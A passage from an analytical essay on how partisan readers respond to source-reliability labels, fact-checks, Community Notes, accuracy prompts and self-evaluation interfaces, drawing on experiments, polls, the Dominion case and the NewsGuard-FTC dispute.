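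Regular viewers can't easily tell when their network skips a story, because the network doesn't say so. They have to learn of the story elsewhere and then notice that their own channel hasn't mentioned it. They may distrust whoever told them the story, but they can check for themselves whether their channel mentioned it.

In a hypothetical example, a Fox viewer thinks there is a 0.70 chance that Fox would report Trump's failings candidly. CNN then reports a failing that Fox doesn't mention, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the story is true. If it is true, a candid Fox would stay silent with probability 0.2, and a Fox that protects Trump with probability 0.9. If CNN made it up, Fox would stay silent either way. The probability of silence is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.76 if Fox is candid and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.97 if it isn't, so her belief that Fox is candid falls only from 0.70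 to 0.65.

A viewer sees many such stories in a month of watching CNN. The effect of ten of them on her belief depends on the kind of distrust she has.

| How she distrusts CNN | Belief that Fox is candid, after ten stories that Fox ignored (0.70 before) |
|---|---|
| She gives each story a separate 0.3 chance of being real | 0.17 |
| She gives a 0.3 chance that all ten are real and a 0.7 chance that CNN invented them all | 0.67 |

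A viewer who doubts each CNN story separately will end up very doubtful about Fox, because CNN is unlikely to have invented all ten stories. But one who thinks CNN fabricates everything will learn almost nothing, however long she watches.

A source label resembles the second row because it gives one rater's verdict, and whether the reader accepts it depends on whether she trusts the rater. Seeing the red shield beside a hundred links gives her no more evidence than seeing it once. A rater could get closer to the first row by listing specific stories that an outlet ignored, which the reader could look up.

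The *Boston Herald* experiments by Chopra and colleagues fall between these two cases, because participants saw the omission without having to find it. Learning this one fact about an unfamiliar newspaper lowered Trump voters' ratings of its accuracy by 0.17 standard deviations when the bias favoured their own side. Loyal Fox viewers' opinion of Fox fell by a similar amount (0.20) after 23 hours of CNN, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

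People may also learn little from a general statement that an outlet is slanted. *Beyond partisan filters* cites a 2020 Pew poll in which 67% of Americans thought their preferred news sources slanted the facts. Readers who already believe this have no reason to change their opinion when a label repeats it, but they may not know which facts their outlet leaves out.

The Fox experiment doesn't prove that discovery works better than a warning. It had no comparison group that was simply told about Fox's omissions, and some CNN hosts may have criticised Fox on air, in which case the paid viewers heard accusations as well as noticing omissions themselves. The change in opinion also concerned Fox's willingness to criticise Trump, so viewers might still have thought that what Fox did report was accurate.

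Kalla said that viewers returned to Fox because they want to watch the side that makes them feel good, an explanation based on belief confirmation. Habit could also bring them back. In a later article, *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue that partisan channels attract people with things unrelated to politics, and that these people form habits of watching channels whose slant they don't fully share. Such a viewer could accept that Fox protects Trump, mildly disapprove, and keep watching because she likes the presenters. Under either explanation, she could accept the evidence, and a label alone seems unlikely to change what she watches.

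### Changing the home page

Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of online partisan media*, tested a gentler change in news habits during the 2018 midterm campaign. They asked a third of their participants to make the left-leaning site HuffPost their browser home page and another third to use Fox News. People in these two groups could also follow their assigned outlet on social media. The remaining third changed nothing. The analysis covers 1,037 Americans and about 19 million website visits.

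This nudge was much weaker than paying people $15 an hour. Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) reports that the HuffPost group viewed about one more page of the site a day, for nearly 50 seconds, and the Fox group viewed nearly four more, for about two minutes. The paid CNN viewers watched an average of about 50 minutes a day.

People in both groups became better at telling real recent events from invented ones, but their political opinions and voting didn't measurably change. This doesn't contradict the CNN experiment, because a couple of minutes a day is little exposure and the researchers assigned outlets without regard to party, so many participants saw more of a site they already agreed with.

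However, trust in the media fell in both groups, although nobody had warned the participants about anything, and the drop was still detectable nearly a year later. Partisan sites may attack other news organisations, or people who see more slanted news may conclude that all news is slanted. Researchers testing warnings could mistake such a drop for an effect of the warning unless their control group reads similar news.

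For designers, the home-page experiment is a useful comparison with NewsGuard's shields, which don't interrupt the reader's routine. Seeing the shields for a month didn't measurably change which sites people visited. In the home-page experiment, changing one browser setting did affect which sites people visited, at least for a while, although nobody gave participants a reason to think better of the site.

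### Judging a rival outlet without reading it

A reader who accepts that her news outlet is unreliable may still think the alternatives are worse. Peterson and Kagalwala (2021), in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that people rarely read the other side's outlets and so judge them by stereotype. The researchers linked a survey to the browsing records of 699 Democrats and Republicans who had visited Fox News or HuffPost at least once. Participants rated each outlet from 0 to 100.

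| Visits to the two sites | Rating of own side's outlet | Rating of the rival outlet |
|---|---|---|
| All to the rival outlet | 53 | 33 |
| All to own side's outlet | 75 | 12 |

These figures come from a straight line fitted to the data and show only a correlation. People may avoid an outlet because they already dislike it. But even people who read only the rival outlet preferred their own side's outlet by 20 points.

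The stereotype is also partly wrong. For the article's *Supporting Information*, the researchers collected 461 headlines from the two home pages on ten random days in 2018 and had online workers classify them. More than half weren't about politics. The workers judged 57% of the political articles neutral towards both parties. People who had seen none of the coverage thought attacks on their own party were the most likely kind of story on the rival site.

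In *Challenging Stereotypes*, Jo (2021) used three survey experiments to test whether reading the rival outlet changes opinions of it, and found that exposure helps only when the story contradicts the stereotype. The second and largest experiment had about 4,100 people whose answers about their party were consistent. Compared with reading nothing, a non-political story raised the rival outlet's rating by 4.6 points, and a neutral political story raised it by 3.3. A story attacking the reader's party lowered it by 1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, an American experiment with 958 people, likewise found few boomerang effects, in which people move further from the side whose news they have seen.

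This may explain why the paid Fox viewers thought less of Fox after a month but no better of CNN. CNN's prime-time programmes in September 2020 were full of criticism of Trump, as these viewers expected. They could learn from CNN that Fox had kept things from them without finding a reason to like CNN.

When people can choose what to read, they avoid stories that would annoy them. In the first of Peterson and Kagalwala's experiments, participants who had read one article could choose a second from the same site. They were as willing to choose a neutral political story on the rival side's site as on their own side's. When the story attacked the party the site opposed, they were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose it on the rival site, where it targeted their own party.

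The gains from non-political stories were larger for Republicans judging HuffPost (7.6 points) than for Democrats judging Fox News (3.8 points). The researchers suggest that Fox's reputation also comes from its cable channel, so a recipe or sports report on the website can't change it much. Even the larger gain is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between the two outlets among people who read only their own side's outlet. Several good articles might have a larger effect, but the experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single story.

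## Surveys and company records: Fox News viewers and platform labels

In early 2023, Fox News viewers could learn from the hosts' private messages that the network had misled them. Dominion Voting Systems, which makes voting machines, was suing Fox for $1.6 billion for airing claims that Dominion's technology had helped steal the 2020 election from Donald Trump. In February and March, Dominion's lawyers disclosed messages in which Fox's stars doubted those claims. The Hill's *One-fifth of Fox News viewers trust network less after Dominion lawsuit revelations* reports that a producer told the host Tucker Carlson he didn't think fraud had swung the election, and that Carlson, according to Dominion, called the story about the software absurd. The next day Carlson promoted allegations of fraud on air. Another host, Sean Hannity, privately called Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani an "insane person",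 then presented Giuliani's legal efforts to viewers as potential evidence of fraud.

Viewers should have found this harder to dismiss than a red shield, because it came from the hosts themselves. But they learned of it through Dominion, which was suing Fox for $1.6 billion. Fox replied that Dominion had cherry-picked quotes and stripped them of context (Bauder, 2023, *Weak ratings make good journalists do bad things*).

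### What Fox viewers told pollsters

The polling firm Maru Group surveyed 1,524 American adults for the trade magazine *Variety* on 10–12 March 2023. Of these, 338 called themselves Fox News viewers, according to Next TV's *Nearly 10% of Fox News Viewers Say They're Watching the Network Less*. Of those viewers, 21% said they now trusted Fox less, 45% still trusted it, 11% had never trusted it and 23% had no opinion. Only 9% said they were watching less, and some said they were watching more.

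As in the *Boston Herald* experiments, more people lost trust than changed their habits. These answers are self-reported, though, and people who had already stopped watching Fox probably wouldn't have called themselves viewers. Audience records don't show a collapse, and Fox averaged 2.2 million prime-time viewers in the week of 6–12 March, more than any other cable channel. But if the 9% had cut their viewing by a third, the total would have fallen by only 3%, which ordinary weekly changes could easily hide.

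The survey also asked about the election. Mediaite's *New Poll Finds Chunk of Fox News Viewers Trust Network Less* compares the 60% of Fox viewers who had heard of the lawsuit with those who hadn't.

| Answer | Had heard of the lawsuit | Had not heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election was stolen | 57% | 54% |
| The revelations had no effect, and I still believe it was stolen | 49% | 51% |
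| I now do not believe it was stolen | 17% | 8% |

In the first row, viewers who knew about the lawsuit were 3 points more likely to believe the false claim. This is weak evidence of a backfire, because there were only about 200 people in one group and 135 in the other, so the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points.

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that nobody randomly assigned viewers to hear about the lawsuit. People who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of it, and they may already have held stronger views about the election. Suppose that 67% of them believed in a stolen election before the filings, compared with 54% of the others. Hearing about the filings could then have lowered belief by 10 points and still produced the published figures. The bias could also run the other way. Mediaite notes that CNN and MSNBC covered the lawsuit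 heavily, so Fox viewers who also watched those channels were more likely to know of it and less likely to have believed the election was stolen before the filings. In that case, the same figures could hide a real backfire.

Viewers who had heard of the lawsuit and those who hadn't seem to have differed beforehand. The Daily Beast reports that 53% of viewers who knew of the lawsuit still trusted Fox. The figure for all Fox viewers was 45%, so only about 33% of those who hadn't heard of the lawsuit can have trusted the network. Hearing about a lawsuit over lying is unlikely to have raised trust by 20 points. People who hadn't heard of it probably paid less attention to the news and had no firm opinion of Fox.

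The last row of the table doesn't measure the effect of the filings either. Among people who had never heard of the lawsuit, 8% said they no longer believed the election was stolen. These people had either just learned about the messages from the survey or changed their minds for some other reason, and the same could be true of some of the 17%.

### Polls of Republicans

Polls of Republicans show a similar pattern, although many Republicans don't watch Fox. YouGov found in mid-March that most Republicans trusted the network. In April, after Fox settled with Dominion for $787.5 million, 51% of Americans told YouGov that Fox hosts had knowingly said false things about the 2020 election, and 21% disagreed. *New poll* (Tandanpolie, 2023) reports that Republicans were almost evenly divided, with 31% agreeing and 34% disagreeing.

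According to Tandanpolie's headline, Fox's reputation had plummeted, but the article gives no earlier figures for the same questions, so the size of any fall is unknown. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, after interviewers described the case, 41% of Republicans said that Fox should be held accountable and 47% said that it shouldn't. A large minority of Republicans therefore accepted serious criticism of the leading conservative network, which is evidence that partisans don't reject all such criticism.

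AP's *Fox News thrives two years after court settlement* (2025) reports that Fox's business had recovered from the case and thrived since. This doesn't prove that the revelations had no effect, since a network can lose some viewers over a scandal and gain others for different reasons.

### Viewers who left for Newsmax

Fox had already lost viewers in November 2020. On election night it correctly declared that Joe Biden had won Arizona, before other news organisations did, which infuriated Trump and his supporters. Bauder reports that Newsmax's prime-time audience rose from 58,000 in the week before the election to 568,000 in the week after. Between the election and Biden's inauguration, Fox fell from first to third among the news networks.

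Fox's audience turned against the network when it contradicted what viewers hoped was true, but hardly reacted in 2023 when evidence emerged that it had told them falsehoods they wanted to believe. This matches the asymmetry in the *Herald* experiments. A preference for news that confirms one's beliefs predicts both responses.

Viewers who cared only about accuracy could also have left, if they sincerely thought Fox was wrong. Suppose a viewer is 95% sure that Trump won Arizona and 90% sure that Fox is a good outlet, which gets 90% of its stories right, rather than a poor one, which gets 50% right. She would expect a good outlet to report a Biden win with probability 14% (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) and a poor one with probability 50%. After Fox reports a Biden win, her confidence that it is a good outlet falls from 90% to 72%. If Newsmax questions the result, her opinion of Newsmax rises for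 the same reason. Carlson wrote to his producer about how much "credibility and trust we've lost with our audience".

The ratings don't track individuals, so they can't show how many of Newsmax's extra 510,000 viewers came from Fox. Fox's rank also depended on how many people its rivals attracted during an unusual few months. Still, the speed of the change shows that viewers can quickly leave their usual channel when a more agreeable one is available. A Fox viewer troubled by the Dominion messages in 2023 would have had to switch to a less agreeable channel or to Newsmax, which had also aired false claims about Dominion and later paid the company $67 million.

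The loss of viewers also changed what Fox's staff were willing to say. When the reporter Jacqui Heinrich tweeted that there was no evidence of voting systems deleting or changing votes, Carlson asked Hannity to get her fired, according to Dominion, and the tweet later disappeared. Dominion argued that executives broadcast false claims to win the audience back. Bauder reports that Fox regained its lead by moving more sharply to the right after Biden took office. Freitag and colleagues found that an outlet loses a little trust when it retracts a false story. Fox's experience suggests that reporting a truth its audience dislikes can do an outlet far more commercial harm.

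### Facebook's "disputed" flags

In December 2016, Facebook announced that it would mark some stories as disputed by outside fact-checkers, according to a history by Northeastern University. A year later it dropped the flags because it feared they would backfire. In *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Lyons (2017), a Facebook product manager, wrote that academic research had shown that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". Facebook would instead show related articles beside a disputed story. Its own research had found that this led to fewer shares of the story than the flag did.

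The evidence for entrenchment was weak even then. By 2016, Wood and Porter's early results had cast doubt on the backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported. Pennycook and colleagues later tested the flag's wording and found that it slightly lowered belief.

Facebook's designers had other, stronger reasons for dropping the flags. The Washington Times (2017) quotes them explaining that readers couldn't easily tell which part of a story was false and had to click too many times to find out. In 2019, Facebook added that the flags had often drawn more attention to the disputed material. A flag can attract extra readers to a false story even if each of them believes it less. The implied truth effect would have been another good reason, since Facebook was flagging only some false stories.

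The claim about sharing is harder to assess because Lyons gives no figures. The comparison was between related articles and the flag, so it doesn't show whether the flag was worse than no flag. People may also share an article less without believing it less.

The flags were probably never Facebook's strongest measure. Lyons writes that a story typically lost 80% of its traffic once Facebook demoted it in people's feeds, while Martel and Rand's warnings lowered willingness to share false headlines by about a quarter. Demotion doesn't depend on whether readers trust the rater, because they don't have to read or accept a verdict.

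Facebook later returned to labels, marking more than 180 million posts as misinformation in the months before the 2020 election, according to Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn't Enough. Here's What Platforms Need to Do Next*. If its managers still feared that labels entrenched false beliefs, they evidently accepted the risk.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would stop working with outside fact-checkers in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that they had been too politically biased and had destroyed trust. Facebook's stated worry in 2017 had been that readers would cling to a disputed story, rather than that they would distrust the fact-checkers.

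PolitiFact, one of the organisations involved, describes how the programme worked. Meta suggested content to check, and the fact-checkers chose claims by their own editorial standards, investigated them and rated them. Meta decided how to act on the ratings. It reduced the distribution of posts found false or misleading and notified people who had shared them.

Critics saw Meta's decision to end fact checking as a concession to Trump, who was about to return to office and had threatened Zuckerberg. When reporters asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Supporters such as Senator Rand Paul called the change an admission of censorship and a win for free speech.

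Research hasn't settled whether fact-checking was biased against conservatives. OPB reports findings that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims. If so, even a fair fact-checker would penalise them more often. But researchers didn't have the data to prove or disprove bias across a whole platform. A conservative user who saw mostly her own side's posts lose reach couldn't have told whether the process was fair.

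### How a Community Note needs support from both sides

Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, modelled on the system that X, formerly Twitter, launched worldwide in December 2022. Users write the notes, and a note appears only if other users who usually disagree with each other support it, so that no single group decides which notes are shown.

On X the process works in these steps:

1. A contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, normally with a link to evidence.
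2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. A program works out each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of her past ratings. Nobody has to state a party.
4. The program estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who share its viewpoint, and how much remains after allowing for that.
5. The note appears under the post if the remaining support is high enough.

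The fourth step uses the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, fₙ is the viewpoint the note appeals to, and the remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score. The program chooses these numbers to make its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. The programmer Vitalik Buterin explains in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) that a note needed a score above 0.40.

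A made-up example shows why a large majority isn't enough. A note has 90 raters on the left (fᵤ = 1) and 10 on the right (fᵤ = −1), and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them.

| Note | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Simple average | Viewpoint of the note (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Yes |
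| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Yes |

Note C has the lowest simple average but the highest score. Note A would have the same score with 900 raters on the left. The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises a high score more than a strong viewpoint, so the program treats support as partisan when the ratings fit either explanation. X has since added further checks.

Meta describes its rule similarly. According to the company's help page, reproduced in *Facebook Community Notes*, the system uses only contributors' rating histories and publishes a note when people who normally disagree both find it helpful.

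In theory, this rule should help with readers who suspect the rater. The reader in the earlier worked example trusted the rater at only 0.3 and believed that a hostile one would condemn her outlet with probability 0.9, whatever the truth. The criticism raised her belief that the outlet was unreliable only from 0.20 to 0.25. If she knows that a note can't appear without support from her own side, she might put the probability of a hostile note appearing at 0.2. The same criticism would then raise her belief to 0.38, and her trust in the rater would rise slightly instead of falling sharply. The benefit depends on her knowing the rule and believing that the company follows it.

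### What the notes achieve

On X, notes reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. In internal tests during the pilot, users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading tweet, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) cites field studies in which notes substantially cut reposting on both sides of politics. Neither result suggests that partisans repost more in defiance of a note, but reposting can fall for reasons other than a change in belief, such as embarrassment.

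Most proposed notes never appear, however. *The Synthetic Media Shift* reports that about 11.5% do and that a tenth of contributors write about 58% of notes. Suppose a note cuts reposts by 30% from the moment it appears, and half of a post's reposts have already happened by then. The post loses 15% of its reposts. If each post gets one proposed note and 11.5% of these appear, the average loss across all posts is less than 2%. This could explain why one study, cited in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), found that introducing the system did not reduce engagement with misinformation on Twitter, even though individual notes reduce reposts.

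The need for agreement may also keep out notes on the most divisive subjects. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that it lets partisans block accurate notes they dislike, even on viral posts with thousands of ratings. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters avoid notes that take work to assess, which would leave the more plausible falsehoods without notes.

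*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable improvement in what people posted after a note corrected their misleading content. These users had publicly committed themselves to the claim, so they had more to defend than an ordinary reader.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* cites an experiment by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) in which people found notes significantly more trustworthy than simple misinformation flags. The advantage came mainly from the explanation in the note rather than from greater trust in ordinary users as fact-checkers. This weakens the case for replacing professionals with a crowd, because professionals can write explanations too. Fact-checkers' stars also outperformed laypeople's in the star-rating experiment.

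Meta has published much less about its system. In September 2026 it announced that 1.4 million American contributors had produced more than 50,000 published notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States had seen one in July. Mündges, who coordinates a European network of fact-checkers and so has a stake in the result, compares the number of notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the European Union in 2025. That is almost a thousand times as many, but software copies a fact-check label onto every duplicate of a false post, while each duplicate needs its own note. The comparison therefore measures how much false content carries a warning, not how many claims someone has checked.

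Duplicates matter more as automated accounts post the same fabricated story hundreds of times. Automation may also help supply notes. Mündges cites a report that eight AI contributors wrote half of all notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

A post with a note on Meta's platforms keeps its normal reach, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker used to reduce it. Lyons considered this demotion one of Meta's best weapons. Mündges adds that the note appears in a smaller font, partly behind a "more" link. Meta now relies on readers to notice and believe the note.

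Meta is testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries and wants them to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. It also asked Meta to release data on the American programme's performance before any expansion. Meta said fact-checkers had destroyed trust, and without such data outsiders can't tell whether that trust has returned.

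Community Notes also judge single posts, so they don't tell readers that their preferred outlet is unreliable. In the state-media experiment, readers who saw three *Global Times* tweets marked false did not trust the outlet any less.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard judges whole outlets, and the United States government has been in conflict with it for much of 2025 and 2026. *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, from the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, describes most of the events. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to be chair of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, soon to be chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that it had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative media.

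| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FTC orders NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications since 2018 |
| February 2026 | NewsGuard sues, after producing more than 41,000 pages |
| April 2026 | The FTC settles with the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis and withdraws its order; a judge refuses NewsGuard an injunction, and NewsGuard appeals |
| October 2026 | A federal appeals court hears the case |

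A separate FTC order approving the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic had effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. The April settlement placed nearly identical conditions on the other three companies. They may not direct clients' money based on an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", or on views about whether its reporting is true, unless the client explicitly asks.

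The government's case is based on competition law. The FTC (2026) accuses the largest advertising agencies of collusion, and its officials believe that agencies used ratings like NewsGuard's to jointly deprive conservative outlets of revenue. In court, the FTC denied retaliating against NewsGuard and said that the company had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks, according to Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*. The FTC dropped its demand for documents because the settlement had made them unnecessary. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation.

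NewsGuard replies that the government is punishing it for its opinions. FIRE (2026), the free-speech group that represents the company, describes the ratings as journalism that the First Amendment protects. NewsGuard says that Newsmax, which it had rated poorly, instigated the campaign. It argues that its criteria are apolitical, that outlets on both sides have attacked its scores, and that the settlement widened the retaliation by keeping more agencies from buying its service.

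The two cases are partly about different questions, since agencies could have colluded even if every rating was fair, and the government could have retaliated even if some ratings were biased. The remedy somewhat supports NewsGuard's argument, because its conditions restrict what each agency does alone as well as what agencies agree together. The FTC can answer that clients remain free to ask for the ratings. The judge refused the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and did not rule on whether the government had retaliated. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, NewsGuard's lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

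The settlement concerns advertisers and doesn't prevent NewsGuard from showing its ratings to readers. But the accusations, endorsed by officials whom conservative readers may trust, give those readers a reason to think NewsGuard is hostile, and readers who suspect a rater of hostility give its ratings less weight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) groups the case with the administration's legal fights with the Associated Press, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, and liberals who side with those organisations may now trust NewsGuard more because it has the same opponent. If so, the same label would now persuade the two parties' readers less equally than it did in 2018, when Gallup/Knight's participants had never heard of the raters.

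## Interfaces that ask readers to judge for themselves

A reader who thinks NewsGuard is hostile to her side can dismiss its red mark without reconsidering the outlet. A self-evaluation display is harder to dismiss because it asks for her own judgement. Some only remind her to think about accuracy. Others give her evidence, a search engine or a chatbot and let her draw the conclusion.

Misinformation researchers tend to like interfaces that let readers judge for themselves. In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions*, Heuer (2025) surveyed 34 researchers who had served on the committees of misinformation conferences and workshops. More than two-thirds supported tools that help people find information about a claim or sources for it, while deleting misinformation was the most controversial measure. But their approval doesn't show that the tools work. Telling people to search online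 for the truth can make them more likely to believe false stories.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short message that reminds people to consider whether news is true before they share it. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* identifies several versions, including a list of tips, a video, a poll question about how much accuracy matters, and a request to rate a single headline. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues, who developed the idea, argue that most people would rather share accurate news but social media distracts them from accuracy.

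A prompt names no false story and no bad outlet, so it gives a suspicious reader no rater to turn against. It also gives her no new information, which limits what it can do. Suppose a person shares a story when

w × (p − 0.5) + a

is above zero. Here p is her belief that the story is true, w is how much accuracy matters to her at that moment, and a is the story's appeal for other reasons, such as embarrassing the other party. In an invented case, a is 0.2 and a prompt raises w from 0.5 to 1.

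| Story | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts it (p = 0.2) | +0.05, shares it | −0.10, doesn't share it |
| She believes it (p = 0.8) | +0.35, shares it | +0.50, shares it more readily |

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports that survey experiments have consistently found that accuracy prompts discourage people from sharing a story only if they already doubt it. A Daily Kos reader who thinks 80% of the site's stories are accurate would therefore have no reason to share them less after a prompt, and might share them slightly more.

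Lin and Pennycook report the largest tests so far, which used advertisements to deliver the prompts. Meta's researchers ran the Facebook experiment in January and February 2023 with 33 million American users. The treatment group saw an accuracy message in place of an ordinary advertisement about three times in three weeks. In the hour after the first message, they were 1.8% less likely than the control group to share misinformation. Nearly all of the effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the previous week. The reduction among them was 2.6%. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

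A separate academic team ran three experiments with 75,763 active Twitter users in the United States and Canada who had recently shared links to low-quality sites or other questionable material. The team assigned about half of them to see about three prompts a day. Over campaigns of 8 to 22 days, this group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group, and the effect didn't fade. Only about 60% of the group saw any prompts, and the researchers estimate a reduction of 6.3% among those who did. A further experiment with 81,290 less active users found no effect.

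Three of the four Twitter experiments counted retweets that linked to poorly rated sites, so they are more directly relevant to outlets than most tests of prompts. But the researchers measured only sharing, not what users thought of those sites or whether they kept reading them. The prompts didn't significantly change the proportion of users' tweets that were low-quality.

In survey experiments, prompts typically reduce willingness to share false claims by 9–10%, whereas Martel and Rand's warnings on individual headlines reduced it by about 25%. The two sets of experiments used different headlines, so the comparison is rough. One would expect warnings to have a larger effect, because they identify the false story, while prompts leave readers to work it out.

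*Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports the opposite result from an experiment on Facebook Messenger that compared the methods directly. Prompts to consider accuracy reduced sharing of COVID-19 misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%, while warning flags and suggested related articles had no measurable effect. The confidence interval for the prompts runs from 0.35 to 4.2 points, so they may have done little better than the flags. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that verdicts work as well everywhere as they do in American surveys.

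Prompts seem to improve what people share more than their opinions of sources. In *Trust issues*, a 2025 study of adolescents, a prompt didn't change how well participants learned to distrust websites that made errors, although older participants shared accurate sites more and inaccurate sites less. The material wasn't political, so loyalty can't explain the lack of effect on learning. Changing whom people follow may be harder still. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges didn't change the follow networks of people who followed misinformation.

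### Whether prompts work for both parties

Researchers disagreed for years about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans, and two opposing teams eventually analysed the evidence together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pools 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The teams ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to define a Republican and which participants to exclude, so that neither side could pick the version it preferred.

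Prompts improved Republicans' and conservatives' sharing discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis. The teams could not settle whether Democrats benefited more. The effect differed significantly by party in half of the versions. Prompts that asked people to evaluate a single headline worked better on Democrats, but this difference depended on how the teams measured people's politics and whom they excluded.

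The Twitter experiments found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans either, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. The margin of error on the difference was about 5 percentage points in each direction, more than the whole effect of the prompts.

A smaller effect on Republicans wouldn't necessarily mean that they resist accuracy prompts. If they sincerely believe more of the false headlines they see, a reminder about accuracy gives them less reason to avoid sharing those headlines, as in the second row of the table above. Stein and colleagues' payment experiments suggest that most of the party gap in belief is sincere.

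### Rating a source before seeing the rating

An interface could ask the reader how reliable she thinks an outlet is, in place of a rating or just before showing one. If the question replaces the rating, it mostly records what she already thinks. Heuer cites work by Pennycook and Rand in which laypeople across the political spectrum could tell mainstream outlets from hyperpartisan and fake ones, so the public's combined ratings are informative. One loyal reader's rating is much less informative. In Peterson and Kagalwala's survey, people who read only their own side's outlet rated it far above the rival.

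Asking first and then showing the rating is more promising. A Daily Kos reader who rates the site 80 and then sees a rating of 40 knows how far apart she and the rater are, and she can't tell herself afterwards that she always had doubts. But people like to be consistent, so she may defend her 80 once she has committed to it.

Duncan's participants lowered their ratings of stories from invented news brands after seeing an algorithm's poor assessment. But nobody in that experiment saw the assessment without rating the story first, so it can't show whether rating first helped or hurt. The headline prompts can't show this either, because participants judge a headline's accuracy but usually never learn the answer.

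An interface that asks for a reader's own answer first could also tailor its explanation of the rating to her. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of explanation with 628 people making decisions with an AI system's help. Most such systems justify only their own answer, but this one predicted what the person would probably choose and explained why its answer differed. People who received these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who received ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while using the system.

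The task had nothing to do with news, and participants had no reason to feel loyal to a wrong answer. An equivalent news label would address the reader's actual reason for trusting the site. For example, if she says she trusts it because it broke an important story last year, the display could confirm this and then list the site's errors from the same period.

### Explanations framed as questions

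An interface can also turn its explanation into a question, so that the reader has to complete the reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether short statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. One group received no help, another received an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and a third received the same sort of information as a question.

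Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement claiming that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing a game. The question version asked whether one player's aggression meant that anyone who plays such games would be aggressive.

People who saw the questions spotted flawed statements better than both people who had no help and people who saw the explanations. The advantage over explanations is more surprising, because the explanations were always right and anyone who simply accepted them would have done well. Danry and colleagues argue that questions engage people's own thinking.

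A question could avoid resistance because the reader reaches the conclusion herself. She doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the video-game question, since she can see that one stabbing proves little about millions of players. In the formula for incomplete trust, her belief then depends little on τ, her trust in the rater.

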